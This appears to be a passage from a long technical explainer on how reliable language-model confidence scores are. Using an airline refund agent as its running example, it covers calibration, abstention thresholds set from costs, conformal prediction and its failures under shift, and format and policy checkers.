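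The opposite mistake, a confidence score that is too low, occurs when a question has several right answers. If a model is asked twenty times to name an over-the-counter headache drug and answers ibuprofen twelve times and paracetamol six times, those 18 answers are all fine, but the disagreement makes the model appear unsure. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, using 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B rose from 48.0% on questions with one right answer to 61.7% on those with six, while its average agreement score fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. That drop was almost three times as large as the 8-billion-parameter version's, probably because the larger model could produce more of the right answers. Adding up the probabilities of several likely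 answers, instead of counting only the most common one, reduced the problem.

An airline's refund agent might correctly offer a refund, a voucher or a new booking for a cancelled flight, so different answers can all be correct. The airline could ask a narrower question, such as whether the passenger is entitled to cash, so that disagreement between answers is more likely to indicate a mistake.

### Why sampled answers can be well calibrated

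A language model's first and longest stage of training only adjusts it to predict the next token in existing text. Nobody trained the model to make agreement among its answers match their accuracy, so it is surprising that the two match at all. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*.

Suppose that on some type of question, 70% of a model's sampled answers share one meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could then make better predictions by lowering the probability of every wording of that answer. Training adjusts the model to make such improvements, so if this one is easy to learn, the model should have learned it by the end of training. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when training rewards accurate prediction of text and the model can estimate from the question alone how its answers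 will be distributed over the different meanings.

Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple prove one part of this argument in full and support the rest with weaker proofs and experiments. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each question. Models with only the first stage of training were nearly all well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters.

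Later training often undid this calibration. Companies usually train a model further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks prefer, and the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after that. Many of these models were overconfident. The original Mistral-7B was fairly well calibrated, as was a version trained to imitate example answers, but calibration became much worse once developers also trained that version on preferences between answers.

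Models without the later training became underconfident when they reasoned step by step. In mathematics, a model often can't predict its final answer before it has done the working, so the second condition fails. On school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but a much smaller share of the samples agreed on it.

The refund agent would almost certainly be a model with later training, and it would probably reason before deciding. An airline therefore can't assume that 70% agreement means a 70% chance of being right. It has to measure how often the agent is right at each level of agreement, using the airline's own requests.

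### Confidence stated in words

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several confidence scores from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model was right 57.2% of the time but gave nearly the highest possible confidence in 97.7% of cases. Its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554, where chance is 0.5. A score calculated from the probabilities of the answer's first token reached 0.701, and classifiers trained on the model's activations reached between 0.619 and 0.837. The model's internals therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it was reflected in the stated confidence.

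Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for a score based on ten samples, but the score appears to count how many of the ten answers were correct, so the airline couldn't calculate it for a live request without already having the right answer.

Models trained to reason at length before answering can have the same problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined three small open models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. On mathematics questions, each stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses, and even its wrong answers mostly had high scores. Before any calibration training, Qwen3-8B answered 59% of questions correctly on eight mathematics tests, with a calibration error of 0.34. On eight tests of general reasoning, it answered 45% correctly, with a calibration error of 0.47.

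A score could also change for irrelevant reasons, such as the wording of the instructions. Xia and colleagues tested this with ten instructions that meant the same thing, including "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". On the two question sets with the fullest results, the average standard deviation of each kind of score across the ten wordings was between 0.01 and 0.11. Most scores were therefore fairly steady, though the changes in wording were mild.

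They also found a more serious problem, which is that most scores hardly moved when the meaning of the *answer* changed, even though two conflicting answers to a factual question can't normally both be right. One of the classifiers reads only the model's activations at the end of the question, so it gives every answer to that question the same score. It still had an AUROC of 0.82 on PopQA, because its scores separated easy questions from hard ones. For the Lisbon passenger, such a classifier would give the same score to "pay $640" and "transfer to staff". It could help the airline find difficult requests, but not choose between two answers to one request.

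Xia and colleagues couldn't include agreement among samples because their measures rely on comparing samples. They also tested only short factual questions in English, so a score might respond better or worse to a change in a refund decision.

### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring AI models encourages overconfidence. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and admitting uncertainty earns none. Developers who want to rank highly therefore have a reason to train models that always guess.

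OpenAI, where three of the four co-authors worked, illustrated this with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

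Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer in each test. For example, a right answer could earn one point, a wrong answer could lose nine and "I don't know" could score zero. An answer with probability p of being right would then score p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than 0.9. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would lose six points on average.

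This explains why developers have had little reason to fix overconfidence, but it doesn't show how much of it comes from test scoring. A better scoring rule also wouldn't give a model information it lacks, so a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would either answer both or decline both.

### Training a model to state its confidence better

Developers can apply a similar idea during training, using a penalty that depends on the stated confidence. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected penalty is:

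p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

The slope of this expression with respect to c is 2(c − p), so the penalty is smallest when c equals p. Overstating or understating confidence therefore increases the expected penalty. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Brier score to models that state their confidence in words. When a model is about to write its confidence, it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner calculates the Brier penalty for each number, weights it by that number's probability, and adjusts the model to reduce the total. The developers need to know only whether each answer was right, not what confidence the model should have stated.

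Three small models were trained on one set of questions, then tested on that type of question and four others. The average calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.277 to 0.108, while that of Qwen2.5-7B fell less, from 0.378 to 0.287. The improvement also varied by type of question. For Llama, the error fell from 0.190 to 0.039 on trivia questions, but only from 0.147 to 0.139 on questions that required an unstated chain of reasoning. An airline would therefore have to check calibration on questions about refunds even if the published averages looked good.

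Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that included the Brier score, its calibration error fell but its AUROC didn't rise. They attribute this to the model learning only from the confidence values it states. If it states 95% almost every time and 30% almost never, it rarely receives the reward for stating 30% on a wrong answer. It can still lower its calibration error by moving from one high value to a slightly lower one.

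They dealt with this by adding an earlier training stage that covered a wide range of confidence values. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and scored each one 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. They set each answer's target confidence halfway between its score and the model's success rate on that question. If 30 of the 50 were right, the success rate was 0.6, so the target was 0.8 for the right answers and 0.3 for the wrong ones. They chose equal numbers of examples for each target value. After both stages, the calibration error on mathematics was 0.086, compared with 0.145 for reinforcement learning alone, and the AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863. On general reasoning, which the training didn't cover, the calibration error was still 0.182.

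The 0.824 figure complicates their explanation, because the untrained model's AUROC on the same mathematics tests was 0.719. Reinforcement learning alone therefore seems to have improved the ranking there, even though the training curve didn't show it. The extra stage clearly helped, but the original method may have been less limited than the curve suggests.

Cacioli's experiment also supports including examples of low confidence in training. He first followed his preregistered plan and trained Gemma 3 4B only on questions where its most common answer was right, so nearly all the confidence targets were high. The AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When he added the questions that the model got wrong, the AUROC rose to 0.774, but the trained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers at 95% were right 77% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22% of the time. Its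 accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 percentage points. Cacioli chose this second version after seeing the first one fail, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Confidence over a task with many steps

A refund agent may have to look up a booking, read the fare rules, check which flights the passenger took and calculate the amount. Suppose a case takes 20 steps, each has a 98% chance of success, and one failed step makes the whole case fail. If the failures are independent, the case's chance of success is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

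If failures at different steps may be related, the chance that all 20 steps succeed could be anywhere from 60% to 98%. For example, each step might fail in two of 100 cases. If all 20 steps fail in the same two cases, the other 98 succeed. If every failure is in a different case, only 60 succeed. A score of 98% at every step is perfectly calibrated either way, so the airline can't tell from the step scores alone which figure is closer.

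Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying the success rates of individual steps can give the wrong overall rate, using two steps whose results depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying gives 25%. If both succeed on heads, the real chance of success is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. For multiplication to be valid, engineers must use the chance that each step succeeds *given that all earlier steps succeeded*. This is hard to estimate late in a long task, because few recorded runs get that far without an error.

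They also measured how errors cluster in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has to find and move objects. They counted a step as correct if it took the agent no further from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would get through those steps without an error, but 62% did. The errors were concentrated in some of the runs, so more of the other runs had none.

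Multiplying *stated* confidences can cause a much larger error. In a separate test with chains of four questions, the product was far too high because the model was overconfident about each answer. Where Lin and colleagues could measure both effects, this overconfidence mattered about ten times as much as the dependence between answers.

An agent can also estimate at each step how likely it is to complete the whole task. Lin and colleagues compared these estimates with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. They fitted the baseline to other recorded runs, so it could learn, for example, that runs still going after 40 steps usually fail. HotpotQA, the other test in the table, consists of questions that require information from more than one article, and the agent had at most six steps to answer each.

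| Model and task | Calibration error: stated | Calibration error: step count | AUROC: stated | AUROC: step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, the stated estimates ranked runs slightly better than the step count did but were less well calibrated, and neither difference was statistically significant. On ALFWorld, the step count was clearly better at both ranking and calibration. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 is well below chance, so its stated confidence tended to be higher in the runs that failed.

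The step count worked well on ALFWorld because successful runs ended early, while failing ones continued towards the 50-step limit. Many refund cases may follow the same pattern. An airline could count the agent's tool calls at almost no cost and send unusually long cases to staff. The count could prove more useful than the agent's own estimate.

Recalibration using labelled runs cut Llama's calibration error to less than 0.001, but only by giving nearly every point in every run the same score. That score matched how often the system was right on average, but its AUROC was 0.498, so it was no better than chance at distinguishing successes from failures.

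Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test in August 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more capable commercial model from Google. It answered 71.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, but its stated estimates had a calibration error of 0.248, twice that of Qwen's. The estimates still ranked runs better than the step count, which carried almost no information because nearly all of Gemini's runs were short. A stronger model therefore doesn't necessarily have better-calibrated confidence, although this result comes from one model on one short task.

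In all four tests, the stated estimates were too high late in the run. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's average estimate was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, which only 15 of the 300 runs reached. The overall calibration error of 0.125 does not show this change. Gemini's estimates were too high at every step, by about 25 points early on and 61 points late, although the late figure comes from only 13 estimates. The airline would therefore have to check calibration separately for short and long cases.

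Sampling is less practical for agents than for single answers. Taking ten samples at each of 20 steps requires 200 model responses, plus the work of deciding which proposed actions are equivalent. The airline also can't run a whole case ten times on live systems if each run might send a payment.

Errors early in a run were especially hard to recover from. In ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama. At that step, the models' stated confidence in the action averaged about 85%. The agent got back to where it had been before the error in roughly 60% of these runs, but it completed the task in only 10% of them for Qwen and 8% for Llama. By then, it had usually used too many of its 50 steps undoing the error.

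## What can be promised if the system acts only when its confidence is high?

The airline's rule of sending every decision scored below 0.9 to staff is an example of *selective prediction*. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the theory behind it to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

Selective prediction lowers the answer rate, which is the share of cases on which the system acts, to reduce the error rate among those cases. Of the 1,000 decisions used earlier to explain calibration, 790 were right, so the agent's error rate is 21% if it acts on all of them. A wrong decision may be a refusal or a needless transfer, so wrong decisions are much more common than harmful refunds. If the agent acts only on the 600 decisions it scored at 0.95, the answer rate falls to 60% and the error rate to 15%. The airline gives up 40% of the automation for a fairly small gain because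 these scores are poor at ranking right decisions above wrong ones.

Developers can also train a model to abstain by itself. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trained a selector for Qwen3-14B. With the selector, the model answered more trivia questions at a lower error rate than with a threshold on a calibrated score, but the paper doesn't treat this as evidence of reliable abstention on other datasets. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of such training came largely from better answers, and much less from better decisions about when to abstain.

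### Setting the limit from costs

Chow's rule sets the limit by comparing the cost of an error with the cost of abstaining. Suppose a wrong decision costs the airline $80 on average and a staff review costs $8. If the agent's decision has probability p of being right, acting on it costs (1 − p) × $80 on average. This is cheaper than a review when:

(1 − p) × 80 < 8, or p > 0.9

In general, the agent should act when p is above 1 − (cost of abstaining / cost of an error). The airline's limit of 0.9 is therefore right if an error costs ten times as much as a review and staff always decide correctly.

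The costs can also vary by case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If a wrong payment loses the whole amount, the limit is 1 − 8/40 = 0.8 for a $40 refund and 1 − 8/640 = 0.9875 for the Lisbon passenger's $640.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the limit the probability falls, so the airline doesn't need quite that much precision. With a limit of 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

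But an overconfident score can make the agent act on a case that should have been reviewed. The 600 decisions scored at 0.95 were right only 85% of the time. With a limit of 0.9, the agent acts on all of them, and its errors cost an average of 0.15 × $80 = $12 per decision. Reviewing them would have cost $8 each, so following the rule costs the airline an extra $2,400.

### Testing the limit on labelled cases

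The airline can measure how often the agent is wrong when its score is above a given limit, instead of treating the scores as probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses labelled cases to calculate, for each possible limit, an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the answered cases. It then chooses the limit that lets the model answer most often while the bound stays within the target error rate.

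Suppose the airline labels 1,000 randomly chosen requests. The agent scores 620 of its decisions above 0.9, and nine of those are wrong. The observed error rate is 1.5%, and the 95% upper confidence bound is about 2.5%. If the airline will accept a 3% error rate, it can use 0.9 as the limit.

If engineers test many confidence thresholds on the same cases, one may look good by luck. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) avoids this by choosing thresholds on one set of cases, then keeping them fixed while calculating bounds on error rates from another set. It also separates wrong answers from attempts to answer questions that have no answer, such as a request that doesn't identify a booking. An answerability score alone did little to limit wrong answers. In models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the upper bound on the rate of wrong answers never fell below 31%. The proposed system therefore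 answers only when separate scores for answerability and correctness are both high.

### Split conformal prediction

A system that is unsure can also return several possible answers. *Conformal prediction* chooses how many to include so that the right one is among them at a stated rate. Suppose the refund agent has four possible decisions: full refund, partial refund, no refund, or transfer to staff. The most common version, *split conformal prediction*, works as follows:

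1. Hold out n labelled cases that nobody used to train or tune the agent.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability the agent gave to the *right* decision. A high score means the agent did badly.
3. Choose a permitted error rate α. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new request, score every possible decision in the same way and include those whose score is no higher than the threshold.

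With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.82, the set for a new request contains every decision with a probability of at least 0.18.

For the Lisbon passenger, the agent gives "full refund" a probability of 0.70, "transfer to staff" 0.22, "partial refund" 0.05 and "no refund" 0.03. The set contains the first two, so the airline sends the case to a person. Suppose another passenger's flight was cancelled and the agent gives "full refund" a probability of 0.95. The set then contains only that decision, so the agent pays the refund.

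The theorem says that:

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α

Here, Xₙ₊₁ is the new request, Yₙ₊₁ is its right decision and C(Xₙ₊₁) is the set. The left side is the *coverage probability*, the probability that the set contains the right decision.

The theorem assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the joint probability of the n labelled cases and the new one, (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₁), does not depend on their order. So if someone shuffled the new case in with the 99 old ones, nothing about the cases would help anyone guess which was new. Random draws from the same stream of requests meet this condition.

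If all 100 cases are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The probability that it is among the 90 smallest, and so within the threshold, is therefore 90/100. This proof doesn't depend on the agent's quality, so the result holds for a bad agent too, but a bad agent's sets will often contain several decisions.

A strict target needs many labelled cases. For an error rate of 0.5%, the formula requires the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which doesn't exist, so the set has to contain all four decisions. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the airline needs at least 999 cases. The 90% is an average over the possible samples of 99 cases. With any one sample, the true rate will typically be about 3 percentage points higher or lower.

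More importantly for the airline, the 90% guarantee doesn't apply separately to the cases on which the agent acts alone. Suppose 6,000 of the day's 10,000 sets contain a single decision, and the other 4,000 all include the right one. The theorem permits 1,000 errors, which could all be among the 6,000, making one in six automatic decisions wrong. To promise an error rate for automatic decisions, the airline needs the kind of bound it calculated from the 620 cases.

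### Removing claims from a message

The agent also writes messages, and nobody can list every possible message and score it. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a method that avoids this problem by removing doubtful claims from a text until the rest is likely to be right.

In "Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees", Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 answer questions and split each answer into separate claims. They scored each claim by sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many contained it. In each labelled answer, they found the highest-scoring false claim, because a threshold above that score would remove every false claim in the answer. They sorted these highest scores and took the threshold at the same position as in ordinary conformal prediction. The same proof applies because the score of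 the highest-scoring false claim in a new answer is equally likely to have any rank among those from the labelled answers.

Suppose the agent writes to a passenger stranded by the storm. "Your flight was cancelled" appears in all five extra samples, "we will pay for a hotel" in four, "we will pay for taxis" in two and "we owe you $600" in one. If a claim must appear in at least three samples, only the first two stay in the message.

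Mohri and Hashimoto checked the answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets by hand. For short biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from less than a third to about 80%. For questions people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points. With only 25 questions for calibration and 25 for testing, the results had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across random splits.

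An answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true. When prompted about John Estes, GPT-4 generated a list of four people with that name and a note that more information was needed. After filtering, the answer described only a blues singer. Every remaining claim may be true, but a reader who wanted the Texan politician would no longer learn that there was more than one John Estes.

Some later studies have had to remove much more text. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered answers from agents that decide when to search for more evidence. The table shows their results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on the Google questions.

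| Target | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Answers fully supported, among those with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 100% | 100% | 65.3% |
| 80% | 79.3% | 63.0% | 78.1% |
| 90% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 84.5% |
| 95% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |

At the 95% target, only about one question in six received an answer, and 89.1% of those answers were fully supported by evidence. The method still met its target because empty answers count as correct, which brought its success rate to about 98%. GPT-6 Luna did better on trivia questions at the same target, where 51.2% of its answers still contained text and 95.6% of those were fully supported.

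These figures come from only 60 questions per dataset, with 30 used for calibration in each split. At the 95% target, the threshold is the highest of the 30 calibration scores, so one false claim with a high score can set it for every answer. A larger sample might mean less text is removed. Each model also judged whether its own claims were supported, so the support rates may be too high.

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) used 2,400 longer texts on eight topics. At an 80% target, the standard method removed 79% to 90% of claims, depending on the topic and on which of two small open models wrote the text. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) notes more generally that a filter can meet its target but keep too few claims to be useful.

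### An average can hide a bad group

Suppose 9,000 of the airline's requests are ordinary and 1,000 involve half-used tickets. If the sets contain the right decision for 94% of the ordinary requests but only 54% of those involving half-used tickets, the overall rate is 90%. The theorem holds even though the right decision is missing from the sets for nearly half of the requests involving half-used tickets.

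Rubashevskii and colleagues measured such differences in texts by Gemma 3 12B. With an 80% target and a single threshold, 87.7% of texts about films had no false claims left, but only 65.1% of texts about artworks did. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, found a larger gap in simulated data with a 90% target. The rate was 90.2% overall but 57.4% for the worst of ten difficulty levels.

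A guarantee for every individual case would solve this, but Ye and colleagues cite proofs that no method can provide an exact one from a finite sample without further assumptions. For example, a January passenger may have a combination of flights, vouchers and hotel bills that appears in none of the 99 labelled cases. Those cases give no information about the passenger's request unless the airline assumes that similar requests behave alike.

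The airline can get a guarantee for each group by calibrating separately on ordinary requests and half-used tickets. It has to choose the groups in advance and label enough cases in each. At a 10% error rate, if a group has fewer than nine labelled cases, every new case in it gets a set containing every possible decision.

Another approach lets the threshold vary with the request. Rubashevskii and colleagues trained a small network to predict a suitable threshold from the text of each prompt, then used fresh labelled cases to correct its predictions. For Gemma 3 12B, this brought the rate for every topic to between 77.7% and 81.4%, and the model kept about as many claims as before. However, the results for individual topics varied more between random splits. The theorem still guarantees only the overall rate, so the improvement for each topic is an observed result.

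Ye and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee that also holds when cases are weighted by features engineers choose, such as an estimate of difficulty. On school mathematics problems with a 95% target, their method raised the worst group's rate from 79.9% to 88.5%, still below the target. The results depend heavily on the choice of features. On trivia questions with a 70% target, the worst group's rate was 49.3% with a single threshold and 62.8% with the features they settled on, but 45.1% with only a measure of how much the model's answers varied.

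### The same model with different settings

Exchangeability can fail even if the passengers and the model stay the same, because operators can change the model's settings. They can change its temperature (the number T in temperature scaling) or reduce its numerical precision, storing its numbers with fewer digits to save memory.

Suppose the airline calibrated its agent at a temperature of 1, and an engineer later lowers the temperature to 0.5 to make the agent's answers more consistent. This squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the Lisbon passenger, "full refund" rises from 0.70 to 0.90 and "transfer to staff" falls from 0.22 to 0.09, although the agent has no new information about the ticket. Because 0.09 is below the old limit of 0.18, the set now contains only "full refund" and the agent pays $640 by mistake.

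In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested how much this matters. They ran eight small language models on four benchmarks of multiple-choice and classification tasks, using every combination of four temperatures and three levels of precision. The table shows how often the sets contained the right answer at a temperature of 0.5 and the lowest precision, averaged over the eight models. The target was 90%.

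| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Calibrated with other settings, average | Calibrated with other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On MobileActions, the fourth benchmark, average losses were within a few points of the target, but six of the eight models still fell below the target under the worst mismatch. On MMLU-Pro, the error rate averaged 36% instead of the nominal 10%, although neither the questions nor the trained models had changed.

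Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that a change in either temperature or precision is enough to cause such losses. Their averages don't fully separate the two, because the "other settings" include calibrations that differ in temperature, precision or both. They also found no simple ranking of changes from safe to dangerous, and some mismatches produced larger sets than necessary.

Recalibrating after every change avoids the problem if the airline knows about the change. If it rents the model, the supplier may alter the precision without telling the airline. Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested a more cautious method, which calculates a threshold for each configuration and always uses the most permissive one. This method restored the target rate in nearly every case but produced larger sets, so more requests would go to staff. It also works only if the airline has calibrated the configuration in use.

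### When the requests change

After the January storm, the 99 cases from June are no longer exchangeable with the new requests. One response is to give more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones. If nine of the 99 June cases involved half-used tickets, but half of January's requests do, each of those nine should count ten times as much as each of the other 90. The threshold then depends heavily on nine cases, and the weighted sample is only as informative as about 33 equally weighted cases.

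This correction assumes that only the mix of requests has changed. If the airline also rewrote its rules on half-used tickets in December, the June labels are wrong for January, whatever weight they get.

Real requests rarely fall into two clear groups. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the weights with a classifier. Each prompt is converted into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the classifier is trained on these lists to tell old prompts from new ones. The more similar the classifier rates an old prompt to the new ones, the more weight that prompt gets. The method needs a batch of new prompts but not their correct answers.

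One study calibrated on one of 17 school and university subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 models. With ordinary conformal prediction and a 90% coverage target, every model fell well below the target on some pairs. Weighting raised median coverage for every model and made severe shortfalls rarer, but it also made the prediction sets modestly larger.

The theorem for this method guarantees 90% minus a gap. The gap is small if prompts with similar meanings have similar score distributions, but the airline can't calculate it without labelled cases from January. Weighting therefore gives the airline a reasonable estimate for the storm, with a weaker guarantee than it had in June.

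The airline can also adjust the threshold as results come in. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple rule for this in 2021. After each case, the working error level changes as follows:

new level = old level + γ × (target − error)

The error is 1 if the set missed the right decision and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a small step size. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. The level therefore settles only if one miss occurs for every nine successes. If the level starts at 0.1, the average error rate after T cases is within 91/T of the target, no matter how the requests change.

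This guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, but it does require knowing the right decision for every case it counts. At five minutes each, labelling all 10,000 requests would take experts more than 800 hours a day. If staff label a random 100 a day, the airline needs 91 days to collect the 9,100 results that bring the bound within one percentage point, which is long after the storm has ended. The guarantee also covers only the average over time, so unnecessarily large sets in February can offset a terrible week in January. Lin, Li and colleagues suggest refreshing their weights as new prompts arrive, which might react faster, but they say it would need new theory.

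### What the airline can promise

If the assumptions hold, the airline can promise that its sets will contain the right decision for at least 90% of refund requests like those it labelled. It can also claim with 95% confidence, based on the 620 tested cases, that at most about 2.5% of the agent's automatic decisions are wrong. Both statements concern how often answers are correct on one defined task.

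Neither puts a limit on harm. A $40 mistake and a $4,000 mistake each count as one error, and an agent can reach the right decision and then pay into the wrong account. A related method, *conformal risk control*, can replace the count of errors with an average loss, for instance in dollars, but only for losses that the airline can measure in its labelled cases and that have a known maximum. If the agent acts alone on 6,200 requests a day, an error rate of 2.5% allows 155 wrong decisions a day, and all 155 could affect passengers stranded overnight.

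## Which outputs can be checked, and how reliable are the checkers?

If the agent makes the right decision but puts the wrong account number on the refund form, a check on the finished form could still catch the mistake. How reliable a pass is depends on what the checker compares the form with. Some checkers compare an output only with a required format, while others compare it with company records, test results or source documents.

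### Getting the format right

Engineers write a *schema*, which lists the fields an output must have, the type of each field and sometimes its permitted range. The airline's schema could require an order number, a reason from a fixed list and an amount between 0 and 5,000. A short program then rejects any output that doesn't match the schema.

Engineers can also prevent the model from writing a badly formed output in the first place. This is *constrained decoding*, and *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) sets it out as a loop that runs once for each token:

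1. Work out which part of the format the output has reached.
2. Find every token that could come next without breaking the format.
3. Set the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescale the rest.
4. Choose one of the remaining tokens and add it to the output.

Suppose the agent has just written the label "amount", and the schema requires a number there:

| Possible next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
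|---|---|---|---|
| A quotation mark, to start a text such as "$640" | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| 640 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.83 |
| 400 | 0.06 | Yes | 0.17 |
| about | 0.04 | No | 0 |

The two allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.36, so the software divides each token's probability by 0.36. This takes very little time because the software can work out the allowed tokens for every position in advance, once per schema (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

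If the software supports every rule in the schema and the model finishes before reaching its length limit, the output is certain to have the right format, but its content may still be wrong. For example, a full $640 refund for the half-used Lisbon ticket fits the schema.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured format and content separately. Five small open models each did 14 tasks, such as extracting the prices from a receipt. Eight of the 70 outputs broke the schema without constraints, and none did with either of two constrained-decoding programs. Some content improved too, because models that had written prices as text now wrote them as numbers.

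Other errors still passed the checks. One task required a web search and an email, but the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, only ever requested the search. The output passed because the schema required at least one action, not both. Another small model included the email and got full marks, but the message body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The study is small, with hand-made tasks and one run of each, but these examples show that a valid format is weak evidence that the content is correct.

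The faster of the two programs took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and slowed writing by at most 3.7%. Constraints can reduce accuracy more than speed. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), the large model Hermes-4-405B got 92.5% of outputs right at the first attempt without constraints but only 35.0% with them. It reached 100% after rounds of repair. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the constraints forcing the model to produce token sequences it would normally avoid.

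### Comparing the output with records and rules

The checker that caught the Lisbon refund compared the form with the booking record. A pass means only that the two match on the fields compared. If the departure gate data arrives late, the record still shows the ticket as unused, and the incorrect refund passes.

Company policies are harder to check outputs against because they are written in ordinary language. Amazon sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that uses a language model to translate a policy into logical rules, which staff can review and correct. A model also translates the agent's answer, and a solver (the kind of program Agent-C uses) determines whether the answer contradicts the rules.

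Air Canada's chatbot falsely told Jake Moffatt that a passenger who had already travelled could get the bereavement fare. To check that answer, the airline could write a rule that a passenger who has already travelled can't get the fare. The answer would translate to "has travelled" and "can get the bereavement fare", which can't both be true under the rule. The solver would report a contradiction, and the airline could withhold the answer.

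A pass here proves only that the translated answer is consistent with the translated rules. If the model translates "after you travel" as "after you book", the false answer may pass. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A refund policy may be easier to translate, and staff can correct the translated rules before use, but they can't review the translation of every live answer.

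Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for its product, which is the vendor's own best-case figure. Accuracy is also a poor measure when mistakes are rare. If 1 refund in 500 is harmful, a checker that accepts every refund is 99.8% accurate.

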